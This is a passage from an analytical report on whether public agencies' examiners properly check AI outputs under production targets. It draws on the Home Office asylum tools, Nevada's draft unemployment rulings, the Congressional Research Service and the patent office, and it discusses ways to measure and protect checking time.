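The interview summary tool took longer to arrive. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by Open Rights Group, dates the tool's rollout to April 2026. The group is a British campaign group that wants the ministry to suspend both tools. Norris told Parliament on 28 April that the summary tool was "not yet fully operational", so officials may have got it gradually.

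The 23 minutes that officials saved in the 2024 pilots does not account for the time specialists spent screening every summary. Even with this screening, 6 of the 26 officials who answered a survey were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42 percent thought they contained the right amount of information. After the rollout, specialists checked only a sample, so officials had to find most of the faults themselves.

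The sample suggests that faults are more common than before. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22 percent. At a second stage, they examined 56 and failed 30, or 15 percent of the original sample. Both rates are higher than the 9 percent that specialists withdrew in the pilots.

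The ministry's definition of failure may also hide some errors. Illingworth (2026) explains in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a blog post that draws on freedom-of-information responses, that a summary fails if specialists find it unhelpful for learning about the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score on that measure does not make it fail. In the pilots, missing information was enough for specialists to withdraw a summary. By that standard, the 2026 failure rate could be even higher, unless specialists already mark badly incomplete summaries as unhelpful.

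Illingworth estimates that the ministry handled about 70,000 cases in those four months. If every case had a summary, specialists would have checked 0.3 percent of them. The ministry has not disclosed how many cases had a summary. If only half did, the share would be 0.6 percent, still well below the 2 percent of decisions that the ministry samples. A minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing of the policy search tool had stopped.

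The ministry checks monthly that officials read all the evidence, as its rules require, but Illingworth reports that this check does not cover the summary. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for politicians, Alsherif and Deen (2026) add that officials do not have to check AI output against its source. An official could therefore read a transcript in March and write the decision from the summary in May without breaking the rules.

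Officials can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. At a failure rate of 15 percent, a thousand summaries would include about 150 bad ones. Officials either missed most of the bad summaries or did not report them. Reporting one takes time and doesn't finish a case, so the low number of reports is weak evidence of the tool's accuracy.

Time pressure during the interview can also make the AI's summary incomplete. The ministry introduced a two-hour interview format in 2023, and about four in five decision-makers who gave an opinion in Tuckett's survey said two hours was not enough. Inspectors found cases in which officials had asked claimants to limit their answers. If an official cuts a claimant short, the transcript will lack the same facts as the summary, so comparing the two will not reveal the gap. The ministry says it has allowed interviews of up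 to three hours where necessary since November 2024.

The ministry does not seem to have used the time saved by the summary tool to make more decisions. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 percent. This doesn't prove that the tool slows anyone down, because the caseload was smaller by then, and the Migration Observatory puts the number of caseworkers at around 2,000 by the end of 2025. But officials remember less of an interview after a longer gap, which gives them more reason to rely on the summary.

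### A new deadline for asylum appeals

Deciding claims faster can also move the work to someone else. As the ministry cleared its older cases, new asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to more than 29,000 in 2023–24. A Home Office unit reviews a limited number of refusals before they reach a judge. Of those it withdrew in 2024, 74 percent had been wrong or partly flawed. That figure covers only refusals the unit chose not to defend, so it is not an error rate for all refusals, but each withdrawal meant somebody had to redo the work.

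In April 2025 appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average and had no time limit, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results*. By August 2026 the average was 67 weeks. The government then set a 24-week limit for new appeals from people in asylum accommodation and from foreign offenders not in detention, as it announced in *Asylum appeals target launched for faster removals* (2026).

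Immigration judges have had training on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot, which can outline and summarise cases but can't analyse evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The backlog of appeals nearly doubled in a year, which is enough to explain both the deadline and the interest in AI.

The limit applies to how long an appellant waits, so the tribunal could meet it by hiring judges or by moving these appeals ahead of others. Neither would reduce the time judges have to check a summary. If the tribunal has to meet the limit by hearing more appeals per judge, checking time will shrink. Judges have some protection against incomplete summaries that asylum officials lack, because the two sides at a hearing can point out omitted facts, though this helps less when the appellant has no lawyer.

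### Nevada's draft rulings

When Nevada denies someone unemployment benefits, they can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and issues a written decision within 30 days. The pandemic left a limited number of referees with a large backlog, and the state began working with Google on an AI tool in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The tool compares the hearing transcript with the law and earlier cases, then drafts a ruling that the referee signs or revises.

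Nevada estimated that a referee takes three hours on average to review a hearing and write the ruling, while the AI takes five minutes (The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*). In March 2026, officials said the old process took anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours, and that reviewing the AI's draft could add 10 to 30 minutes (The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*).

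A headline quotation in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* puts the objection that the state will get the savings it wants only if the review is "very cursory". Whether that is true depends on the case:

*referee time saved = s × W − c*

Here *s* is the share of drafts that the referee can sign, *W* is the time needed to write a ruling without AI and *c* is the time spent reviewing the draft. The formula assumes that the referee spots every bad draft and rewrites it from scratch. Nevada's contract with Google requires the tool to be right 90 percent of the time. At that rate, a draft that takes 10 minutes to review saves an average of 152 minutes on a ruling that would have taken three hours, and one that takes 30 minutes to review saves 132. On a ruling that would have taken 10 minutes, even a draft that takes 10 minutes to review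 adds an average of one minute to the referee's work.

The objection is therefore correct for easy appeals. For hard ones, the state could allow a much longer review than it expects and still save time. If fully rechecking the hearing and the documents took two hours, the tool would save 42 minutes, or 23 percent. That is much less than the saving from cutting three hours to five minutes, and a manager who had planned around the larger saving would have to give up most of it.

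A referee who held the hearing can spot misreported testimony from memory, so a short review is more useful than it would be for someone new to the case. Other errors are harder to spot. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, says both problems are fixed.

The agency's account of the savings is unreliable. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, reported that the tool had cut the time to a decision by up to 75 percent and significantly improved consistency. But in March 2026 the tool was still weeks from launch because its accuracy had been lower than the agency wanted, so at best the 75 percent figure comes from tests.

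Accuracy will be harder to measure now than it was in testing. The agency tested the tool on old appeals, which referees had already decided without it. In live cases the referee sees the draft first, so a signature could mean that the referee agreed with it or that the referee lacked the time to check it. The award entry describes using referees' decisions and feedback to refine the AI, so if referees sign faulty drafts, that process could reinforce the mistakes. Skip Daly, a state senator who opposes the tool, worries that referees will come to rely on it too much: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

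Nevada's backlog had subsided before the launch, which gave it an advantage over the Home Office. The agency could let referees spend most of the saved time on reviews without missing a public goal. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, has since described the tool as in use. Neither the award entry nor the March report gives an output target for referees or a minimum time for reviewing a draft, so they can't show how the agency used the saved time.

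### Bill summaries that Congress's researchers rejected

The US Congressional Research Service has a backlog of bill summaries, mostly for bills that never reach the House or Senate floor. It tested six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI*, 2026).

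With so few usable drafts, the tool would have added work. If an analyst needs an hour to write a summary and can use 3 drafts in 100, reviewing each draft must take less than 1.8 minutes to save any time, which is too short to check a summary against a bill of any length. This assumes failed drafts are worthless, but an analyst might be able to repair some of them faster than writing new ones.

The result is weak evidence of what the newest models can do. Some of the models tested were probably well out of date by June 2026, and the service plans to test five AI products in fiscal year 2027. The result also depends on the standard the service used. The Home Office asks whether a summary helps an official who is also supposed to read the transcript, while the research service asks whether a summary is fit to give to Congress. A draft could pass the first test and fail the second, so an agency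 with a lower standard will record a larger time saving from the same model.

The service kept its standard despite the backlog. It asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and developers, and Donfried said that AI was not ready to replace staff. The comparison with examiners is loose because the service's analysts do not decide legal cases and FedScoop mentions no individual quotas. Also, members of Congress, who control the service's budget, can see a poor summary, whereas the Home Office does not show asylum claimants the AI summaries of their interviews.

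### Whether AI raised the targets

| | Home Office | UK immigration tribunals | Nevada | Congressional Research Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target or deadline before | Personal output targets; goal for the caseload | No time limit on appeals in April 2025 | Written decision within 30 days | Backlog of summaries |
| What the AI produces | Interview summaries; answers on country policy | Case outlines and summaries | Draft rulings | Draft bill summaries |
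| Time saved | 23 and 37 minutes per case, timed by officials | – | Three hours cut to five minutes before review, by the agency's estimate | Probably none; under 3 percent usable |
| What happened next | Higher output targets in July 2025; fewer staff | 24-week limit for some appeals | No change to the 30-day limit reported | Request for money and five more staff |
| Checking time | Not measured separately; officials must read all the evidence | – | 10 to 30 minutes, by the agency's estimate; no minimum reported | Not reported; staff judged the test results |

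None of the four cases shows an agency raising a target because AI had saved time. At the Home Office and the immigration tribunals, a tighter target and AI merely appeared together, as they did at the US patent office. Judging Nevada would require its referees' output targets from before and after the launch. The Congressional Research Service is a counterexample, since it kept its standard and asked for more staff.

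The Home Office comes closest to a ratchet. Its targets rose in the same month that the last units got the policy search tool, but most of the officials surveyed had not used any AI by then, and the September deadline gave managers a separate reason to want more decisions. Managers may still have raised the targets because they expected the tool to save time later. The size of the increase and the results of the time-and-motion study would help show whether the tool led to the higher targets, particularly if the study recorded which officials were using it.

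## How to tell unchecked acceptance from justified agreement

If the AI makes fewer mistakes than a person in a hurry, examiners may do better to accept its output than to second-guess it. This is a serious argument for managers who give examiners little time to check. An agency can test it, but could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the figures it most likely has on hand, such as override rates and processing times.

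### When a check does more harm than good

An examiner who checks an output may miss an error, but may also overturn an output that was right. A check therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

*p × d > (1 − p) × w*

As before, *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, and *d* is the chance that a check finds the error. The new term, *w*, is the share of correct outputs that examiners overturn.

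Suppose the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time and examiners wrongly overturn 2 percent of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, 50 outputs are wrong and 950 are correct. Examiners who check carefully and catch 60 percent of the errors correct 30 decisions but wrongly overturn 19 correct ones, which leaves 11 fewer errors than no check. Examiners who hurry and catch 20 percent correct only 10 and still wrongly overturn 19, which leaves 9 more errors, so a rushed check can be worse than none. On these figures, examiners have to catch more than 38 percent of the AI's errors for checking to reduce the total.

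A more accurate tool makes it harder for checking to reduce errors overall. If only 3 percent of outputs are wrong, even the careful check adds slightly more errors than it removes, unless examiners also become less likely to overturn correct outputs.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a refugee is five times as bad as wrongly granting protection, the hurried check is worth keeping for AI drafts that refuse a claim, because correcting 10 wrongful refusals outweighs wrongly granting 19 claims. For drafts that grant protection, the same check does much more harm than good.

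Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, measured both wrongly accepted matches and wrongly rejected ones. In their study, 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs of photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as a match, and three showed the same person. The volunteers had no time limit and did not see the algorithm's verdict.

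The volunteers wrongly accepted under 10 percent of the false matches at looser security settings and 21 percent of those at the strictest. But they accepted only 67 percent of the genuine matches, counting "I am not sure" as a rejection. At those rates, review at the strictest setting would reduce the total number of mistakes only if more than about 30 percent of the algorithm's matches were wrong. Real reviewers would probably reject fewer genuine matches, because the researchers had picked the genuine pairs with the lowest similarity scores. A border agency might also tolerate many false alarms to stop one impostor. The volunteers were not examiners, but the study shows that reviewers can catch most false matches and still make too many other mistakes for the review to be worthwhile.

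Telling hurried examiners to be more sceptical may not help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, a framework that separates people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and their readiness to object. Examiners who object more readily, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, raise both *d* and *w*.

The managers' defence also depends on knowing *p*, the share of drafts that are wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much evidence this requires. In one example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, while a missed error adds ten hours of work later. Checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts are wrong. To be 95 percent confident that a tool's error rate is that low, an organisation would have to audit 352 drafts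 and find no errors.

Lijo also tested what happens when the estimated error rate is too low, using an AI model as the reviewer. When told that the drafting AI's error rate was one tenth of its true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may react differently, but an agency that relies on an outdated accuracy test would give its examiners the same kind of false information.

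### Override rates

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, since the agency only has to compare the AI's output with the final decision. A rate near zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking. As *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out, agreement with the AI does not show whether the person was right to agree.

A higher rate isn't necessarily better either. The table applies the earlier assumptions to 1,000 cases and adds an examiner who overrides outputs at random.

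| Examiner | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Checks in a hurry | 29 | 10 | 19 | 59 |
| Checks carefully | 49 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Overrides at random | 49 | 2 | 47 | 95 |

The careful examiner and the random one have identical override rates, yet the random one leaves more than twice as many wrong decisions.

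*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied judges who decide on bail with the help of an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An agency that set a minimum override rate would get more overrides from both groups.

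*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied how child-welfare staff decided which calls to investigate when the risk score on their screens was wrong. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the rest. They were evidently using information other than the score. This is direct evidence of useful scrutiny by public officials, though it doesn't show how their workload affected it.

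That study was informative because it separated wrong scores from right ones. If an agency later establishes which outputs were wrong, it can do the same by reporting separately how often examiners overrode wrong and right outputs.

Comparing override rates across workloads can also help distinguish unchecked acceptance from justified agreement. The AI doesn't become more accurate in the last week of a quota period, so if the cases are similar, examiners should find as much to correct then as in the first week. If they check carefully at first and hurriedly at the end, the override rate would fall from 4.9 to 2.9 percent on the table's figures, entirely because they would miss more errors.

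An agency would need roughly 1,500 decisions from each part of the period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall. A large office could collect that many, but one patent examiner handles far fewer cases in a year.

The cases also have to be comparable. Examiners who are behind may save easy files for the end, and easy files need fewer overrides. The agency can reduce this problem by comparing cases of the same type, or looking at days when work piled up for reasons outside the examiner's control, such as a colleague's illness.

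Even a clean comparison leaves some doubt about why the override rate fell. Overriding often takes longer than accepting, so the rate can also fall because hurried examiners find errors and sign anyway. Training them to spot errors would not help in that case.

### Time logs and opened files

Time logs can prove that nobody made an independent check, at least in extreme cases. The best-known example is from Cigna, a private health insurer. Its software compares the diagnosis on a bill with a list of conditions for which the company considers the test or treatment necessary, and company doctors then sign the refusals.

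According to internal records that ProPublica obtained with The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, while spending one minute on each file would have taken 5,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 refusals in 10 seconds, and former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

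Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) said the process used neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm, applied to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and took place only after treatment. In a longer reply, Cigna said the system automatically paid 94 percent of the claims it handled, that refusals were less than 1 percent of all the company's claims, and that a doctor's office could resubmit a refused claim with a corrected diagnosis code.

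The log's average of 1.2 seconds per file is too short for anyone to read a medical file, so if the records are accurate, the doctors were deferring to the software. But the log doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. If most resulted from coding mistakes that a doctor's office could fix, reading every file might have changed few outcomes. To find out, Cigna or a regulator would have to review a random sample of the files.

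A class action over the system may produce more evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed in March 2025. The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend them. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed March 2027 as the deadline for finishing their arguments over whether the plaintiffs can represent a wider group.

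Less extreme times are harder to interpret. An examiner who spends ten minutes on a file may be testing the AI's summary or answering email. Shorter times can be reasonable when a tool improves. In Lijo's model, a sensible reviewer who needs five minutes on average to find an error spends about eleven and a half minutes less on each check when the AI's error rate falls tenfold, as long as checking is still worthwhile. A drop in average time after an upgrade therefore doesn't prove that examiners have become careless.

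Time logs can mislead in the opposite direction when managers use them as targets, because a doctor who catches errors by reading the file looks slow. Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who reviewed cases that nurses had flagged, told Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’*, that her bosses warned her to work faster or risk dismissal. She cleared fewer cases than many colleagues, and said she was researching guidelines and reading patients' records. In one file she noticed that a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would probably have led to a wrongful refusal. Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, according to a copy of the article posted by PNHP, a doctors' group.

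A record of which files an examiner opened before approving an AI output is more specific evidence of checking. An asylum official who didn't conduct the interview and never opened the transcript can't have checked the AI's summary against what was said. Opening the transcript proves much less, because the official may not have read it or may have read it months before the summary existed. The log should therefore record when the official opened the transcript, which pages they viewed, and whether they returned to it after seeing the summary.

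For patent searches, the equivalent measure is whether the examiner ran any query besides the compulsory AI search. Counting those extra queries would show whether examiners search less when they are behind on their quotas. But once examiners know that managers are counting, they can run a token query or click through a transcript in seconds.

### Seeded errors and blind second reviews

A seeded error is a mistake that an agency places in the work to see whether reviewers catch it. It measures *d* directly, which logs cannot do. An agency might change a date in an AI summary or remove a relevant patent from a list of search results, then intercept the decision before it affects anyone.

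One examiner will see too few seeded errors for a precise score. If an examiner catches 6 out of 10, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 26 to 88 percent. If an office catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50 and 70 percent. An agency could use office-wide results to compare busy and quiet periods, but rating individuals on a handful of seeded errors would be unfair.

The planted mistakes also have to resemble the tool's real ones. Edakoth and colleagues found that the share of false matches that reviewers accepted varied nearly twofold between four algorithms of similar accuracy, and more than doubled between the loosest and strictest settings. Errors copied from an old version of a tool, or invented by a manager, could be much easier to spot than the ones the current version makes. An agency might then conclude that its examiners were catching most errors when they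 were catching few of the real ones.

Too many seeds can also change how examiners review. Edakoth and colleagues warn that their mix of nine false matches to three genuine ones may have made volunteers readier to answer "different". Similarly, examiners who expect one in ten summaries to be a seed will check more closely than usual and may overturn more correct summaries. Seeds don't measure *w* either, so the agency still has to find out how often examiners reject correct outputs.

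A blind second review can measure both. Another examiner decides a random sample of cases from the underlying file, without seeing the AI's output or the first examiner's decision. The agency can then compare the second decision with the other two and count how many AI errors the first examiner corrected or missed, and how many new errors the first examiner introduced. Lijo recommends blind audits of finished work, with and without the tool, to see whether more errors get through when examiners use it.

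The results also show how the examiner's decisions compare with those the AI would have made alone, and the examiner's can be better. In a field experiment on child protection, *Better Together* (2025) found that staff using an algorithm investigated Black children and other children at more similar rates than either staff alone or the algorithm alone. The agency could not have discovered this by measuring only how often staff agreed with the algorithm.

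Second reviews take a lot of time, and hurried ones are of little use. By GAO's figures, repeating a full patent search takes about ten hours, so reviewing 500 searches would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Reviewers can also be wrong, and careful officials may disagree about whether an invention was obvious or an asylum claimant is believable. An agency can estimate how much disagreement is normal by having two reviewers decide some of the same cases blind. But if both use the same AI search as the first examiner, all three may miss the same document.

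### Reversals on appeal

Appeals provide an outside judgement on the decision, but only a small and unusual share of cases get that far. Cigna estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal refusals from its code-matching system. One patient, a doctor, appealed over a $350 blood test and lost at first. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary. Most people would probably pay a bill of that size or give up sooner, so their cases would never appear in the reversal figures.

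If asylum officials started deferring to AI drafts that recommended granting protection, claimants' appeals would reveal almost none of the resulting errors, because claimants have little reason to appeal a decision in their favor.

Competitors can challenge a U.S. patent after the patent office grants it, but fewer than 1 percent of patents face a challenge before the office's appeal board, according to GAO. The board fully or partly invalidated about a third of the patents in proceedings that ended in fiscal year 2023. The share of all patents that are invalid could differ, because competitors choose which ones to challenge.

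These challenges uncover the kind of mistake that deference to an AI search would cause. The patent office studied them and found that in most instances the original examiner had not seen the earlier documents the challenger used. But the challengers' lawyers can spend far more hours searching than an examiner gets. Better AI search would help them too, so reversals could rise even if examiners worked as before. The evidence may also arrive years after the decision, when the office could have changed both the tool and the quota.

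### What GAO found in the patent office's quality reviews

The patent office's existing reviews of examiners' work might not show a rise in deference. GAO's 2025 audit found that supervisors did not have to choose work at random and could leave errors out of the score, and that examiners could pass with errors in every review.

About half of senior examiners received only the minimum of eight reviews a year in 2022 and 2023. An office action with five clear errors counted the same as one with a single error. Officials who had done these reviews said they usually charged an error only if the examiner had made the same kind repeatedly. That may be a sensible way to teach, but it means errors from a new habit, such as relying on an AI search list, would at first not count toward the score.

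The office has since doubled the number of in-depth reviews to sixteen a year, which helps only a little. Suppose an examiner stops checking AI search results, and the share of office actions with a serious fault rises from 10 to 15 percent. In sixteen randomly chosen reviews, a supervisor who notices half the faults would find an average of 1.2 a year instead of 0.8, a difference too small to distinguish confidently from chance.

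A separate quality team reviews about 12,000 randomly chosen office actions a year, roughly 1 percent of the total. These reviews are much better suited to detecting a change across the whole office. Under the same assumptions, the team would find 900 faults instead of 600.

But when the office corrects the team's mistakes, it mostly changes results from non-compliant to compliant. GAO identified 41 reviews between fiscal year 2021 and May 2024 in which managers later changed the result, and 39 of them changed in that direction. The formal record contained no explanation for 30 of the 41 changes. The team completed around 44,000 reviews in that time, so the changes are too few to affect the published rates much. Managers rarely recheck work that the team has passed, which is a larger problem because an error that both the examiner and the reviewer missed is likely to stay hidden.

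How the office reports the results can also hide a decline. In fiscal year 2023, between 92 and 98 percent of the reviewed office actions complied with each of four legal requirements (novelty, obviousness, clear disclosure and the kinds of invention that qualify for a patent). Only 84 percent complied with all four, because different office actions failed different requirements. For example, if 2, 3, 4 and 8 percent fail the four requirements and the failures are unrelated, about 16 percent fail at least one.

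If weaker searching cut compliance with one requirement from 96 to 93 percent, the office could still report a range of 92 to 98 percent, even though the share complying with all four requirements had fallen to about 81 percent. The office calculates that overall figure but had no goal for it. It agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to set such a goal, but GAO still listed all of them as open in November 2025.

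Better sampling and reporting still wouldn't show whether examiners are deferring to AI, because these reviews only check for errors. If an examiner stops checking a search tool that is right 95 percent of the time, most of the office actions will contain no error for a reviewer to find. A reviewer can discover that the tool missed a document only by searching again without relying on that tool.

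Compliance could even improve as more examiners defer to the tool, if it is better than the hurried searches it replaces. The office might then not learn how few examiners were still checking until the tool began to fail, for example on a new technology whose vocabulary it handled badly. To find out earlier, the office would have to compare the documents the AI listed with those examiners found independently, and see whether examiners searched less on their own as their workload rose.

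## Ways to protect time for checking

An agency that finds its examiners accepting AI output unchecked can adjust production targets so that time spent checking counts against them less, or redesign the work to make checks harder to skip. There is direct evidence that examiners do better work with more time, but it predates today's AI tools. Most evidence on redesigning the work comes from laboratory studies, and some of the remedies appear never to have been tested on examiners.

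### Credit for checks and overrides

In the asylum example, writing a decision from an AI summary takes 80 minutes, and checking the summary takes another 50 that officials get no credit for under the quota. The agency could instead credit 80 minutes for each decision and 50 for each recorded check. An official who makes 16 decisions a week and checks every summary would then earn 2,080 minutes of credit, the same as a colleague who makes 26 decisions and checks none. Checking would no longer hurt anyone's rating.

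The best evidence for giving examiners more time per case comes from February 2010, when the US patent office gave every examiner two more hours per application and decisions on secondary drug patents improved. Examiners evidently used some of the time well, although the office had not reserved it for checking. More time per case also means fewer decisions. If officials decided 16 claims a week instead of 20, the agency would need 25 percent more of them to keep up.

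Separate credit for checking fails if examiners can claim it without doing the work. If an agency gives credit for opening a transcript, examiners will open a lot of transcripts, whether or not they read them. The agency could give credit only for checks that leave evidence, such as a note of the page that supports each important fact, and repeat a few of those checks at random. Or it could lower the quota, which would leave examiners no credit to claim falsely but would let them spend the time on something else.

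*Decreasing the Patent Office's incentives to grant invalid patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) proposed more examination time, new fees and limits on repeat applications. A brief from The Hamilton Project (2023) adds that the extra time should go particularly to examiners at higher pay grades. In October 2025 the Patent Office instead cut examination time, with the largest cut at grade 15.

Overrides need more credit than acceptances because they take longer. In the benefits example, a claim takes 12 minutes if the adjudicator accepts the AI's proposal and 35 if they override it, so an override has to earn about 2.9 times as much credit to be equally attractive. An adjudicator who then overrode every doubtful proposal would finish about 126 claims a week, compared with 160 under the tighter quota.

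If the agency sets the credit for an override too high, examiners gain by rejecting correct outputs. At four times the rate for an acceptance, each override would earn 48 minutes of credit for 35 minutes of work. The safest rate is therefore the measured time for an override, with a second examiner reviewing a sample of overrides. No agency appears to have published a trial of this arrangement.

### Freezing targets and pausing deadlines

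An agency can also keep its targets unchanged when it introduces a tool, and raise them only after measuring how long a proper check takes. Examiners would have the same number of cases as before and more time for each. The Home Office raised its targets before measuring how long checks took.

A freeze delays the benefits of the tool. In the asylum example, officials could safely go from 14 decisions a week to 16, so a six-month freeze means about 52 fewer decisions per official. The measurement taken during the freeze can also be wrong. If examiners are rushing during the study, the agency will base the new target on rushed checks. If they know that slower work will earn them an easier target, they have the same reason to hold back as Roy's machinists. Timing a small group whose pay and ratings don't depend on the result would reduce both kinds of error.

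Managers can end a freeze whenever they want. A minister who has promised to clear a backlog by December is unlikely to wait for a study that ends in March.

When the pressure comes from a deadline, the agency can stop the clock if an examiner finds a problem. An examiner who sees that an AI summary contradicts the transcript would flag the case, and it would come off the list of cases due that week. Drug regulators already do something similar. The FDA can extend a review by three months when a company submits major new information, and the European Medicines Agency stops its 210-day clock while a company answers questions. Both depend on the applicant supplying information, and neither was designed to handle doubts about AI output.

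Pauses make some applicants wait longer. If examiners paused one case in five for three weeks, the average wait would grow by about four days. Examiners could also pause cases just to avoid missing a deadline, so the agency would have to publish how often they pause cases.

A larger weakness is that a pause helps only an examiner who has already found the problem. Someone who never opened the transcript has no reason to ask for a pause. Even with a pause, an examiner who has a quota as well as a deadline must still make time for checking.

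### First judgements and forced pauses

Examiners could record their own view before seeing the AI output. A patent examiner would run a short search before opening the tool's list, and an asylum official would note the main facts and doubts right after the interview. In the alien-medicine experiment, time pressure raised overreliance less among people who answered before seeing the AI's advice, but they took about a third longer than those who saw it immediately.

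In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. A further drawback of recording a first judgement may therefore be that examiners reject more good advice along with the bad, which matters most when the tool is accurate.

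Writing a first view before seeing the AI's summary also takes a lot of time when the summary is meant to replace reading. An official who interviewed the claimant yesterday can write a first view in a few minutes, but one who inherits the case six months later would have to read the whole transcript, so the summary would save very little time.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to interrupt quick agreement with an AI. They asked 199 people recruited online to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to click to see the AI's suggestion, some had to decide before seeing it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation.

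Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so examiners may press managers to remove them. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. A 30-second wait adds only ten minutes a week for an official with 20 claims a week, but it is far too short for reading a transcript, and an examiner can spend it on email.

None of those designs made participants write down why they agreed. In the closest study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students on a flight simulator made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or accuracy. People may therefore check more carefully when they expect to be asked for reasons. But the students could check the aid at a glance, whereas an examiner who is short of time may give stock reasons instead of checking.

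### Fully checking one case in ten

If an agency doesn't have time to check everything, it can fully check a random sample of cases and review the rest lightly. For most patent applications, an examiner would open the documents the AI listed and run two or three queries. After the examiner finished, a computer would pick one in ten applications at random, and a colleague would do a full search on those without seeing the examiner's search.

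The staff needed can be estimated from the patent office's own figures:

- The office received about 527,000 new applications in fiscal year 2024, so a tenth is 52,700.
- A full search takes about 10 hours, which makes 527,000 hours a year.
- An examiner has about 62 examining hours a fortnight, or roughly 1,610 a year.
- The searches would therefore occupy about 327 examiners, or 3.7 percent of the workforce.

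Allowing an hour per case to resolve disagreements would take another 33 examiners. The total would equal about two thirds of the 542 examining positions in the office's latest budget request, and the examiners in that total would not be available to work on the backlog.

These checks would catch few errors directly. Suppose AI-assisted searches miss an important document in 5 percent of cases and a second search finds 80 percent of those documents. The colleagues would correct about 2,100 of the 26,350 faulty searches, leaving 92 percent uncorrected.

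The sample is more useful for measurement, but measurement alone doesn't require sampling one case in ten. A random sample of 500 searches would estimate a 5 percent error rate to within about two percentage points. The larger sample can also give separate results for each technology and make examiners expect that someone may repeat their search.

Field evidence from outside examination shows that officials respond to audits. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken told some Indonesian villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their road projects, when the usual chance was 4 percent. Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. Going from a 4 percent chance of an audit to certainty is a much larger change than going from no repeated searches to one in ten, and the officials were stealing rather than skipping checks.

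Random checks also need protection from managers, who may use the hours set aside for rechecking to decide more cases when a backlog grows. The Home Office has already cut the share of asylum decisions it samples. An agency should lower examiners' quotas in advance to allow for these hours and publish how many checks it completed.

### Is thorough examination worth the money?

All of these remedies take time, and the best-known argument against spending more time examining patents is Lemley's *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001). Lemley estimates that owners litigate at most 2 percent of patents, and that about 5 percent are either litigated or licensed for royalties. He argues that examining every patent carefully wastes money on the other 95 percent, so it is cheaper to let courts examine the few that matter. He calls the office "rationally ignorant" because finding out whether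 each patent is valid would cost more than the answer is worth.

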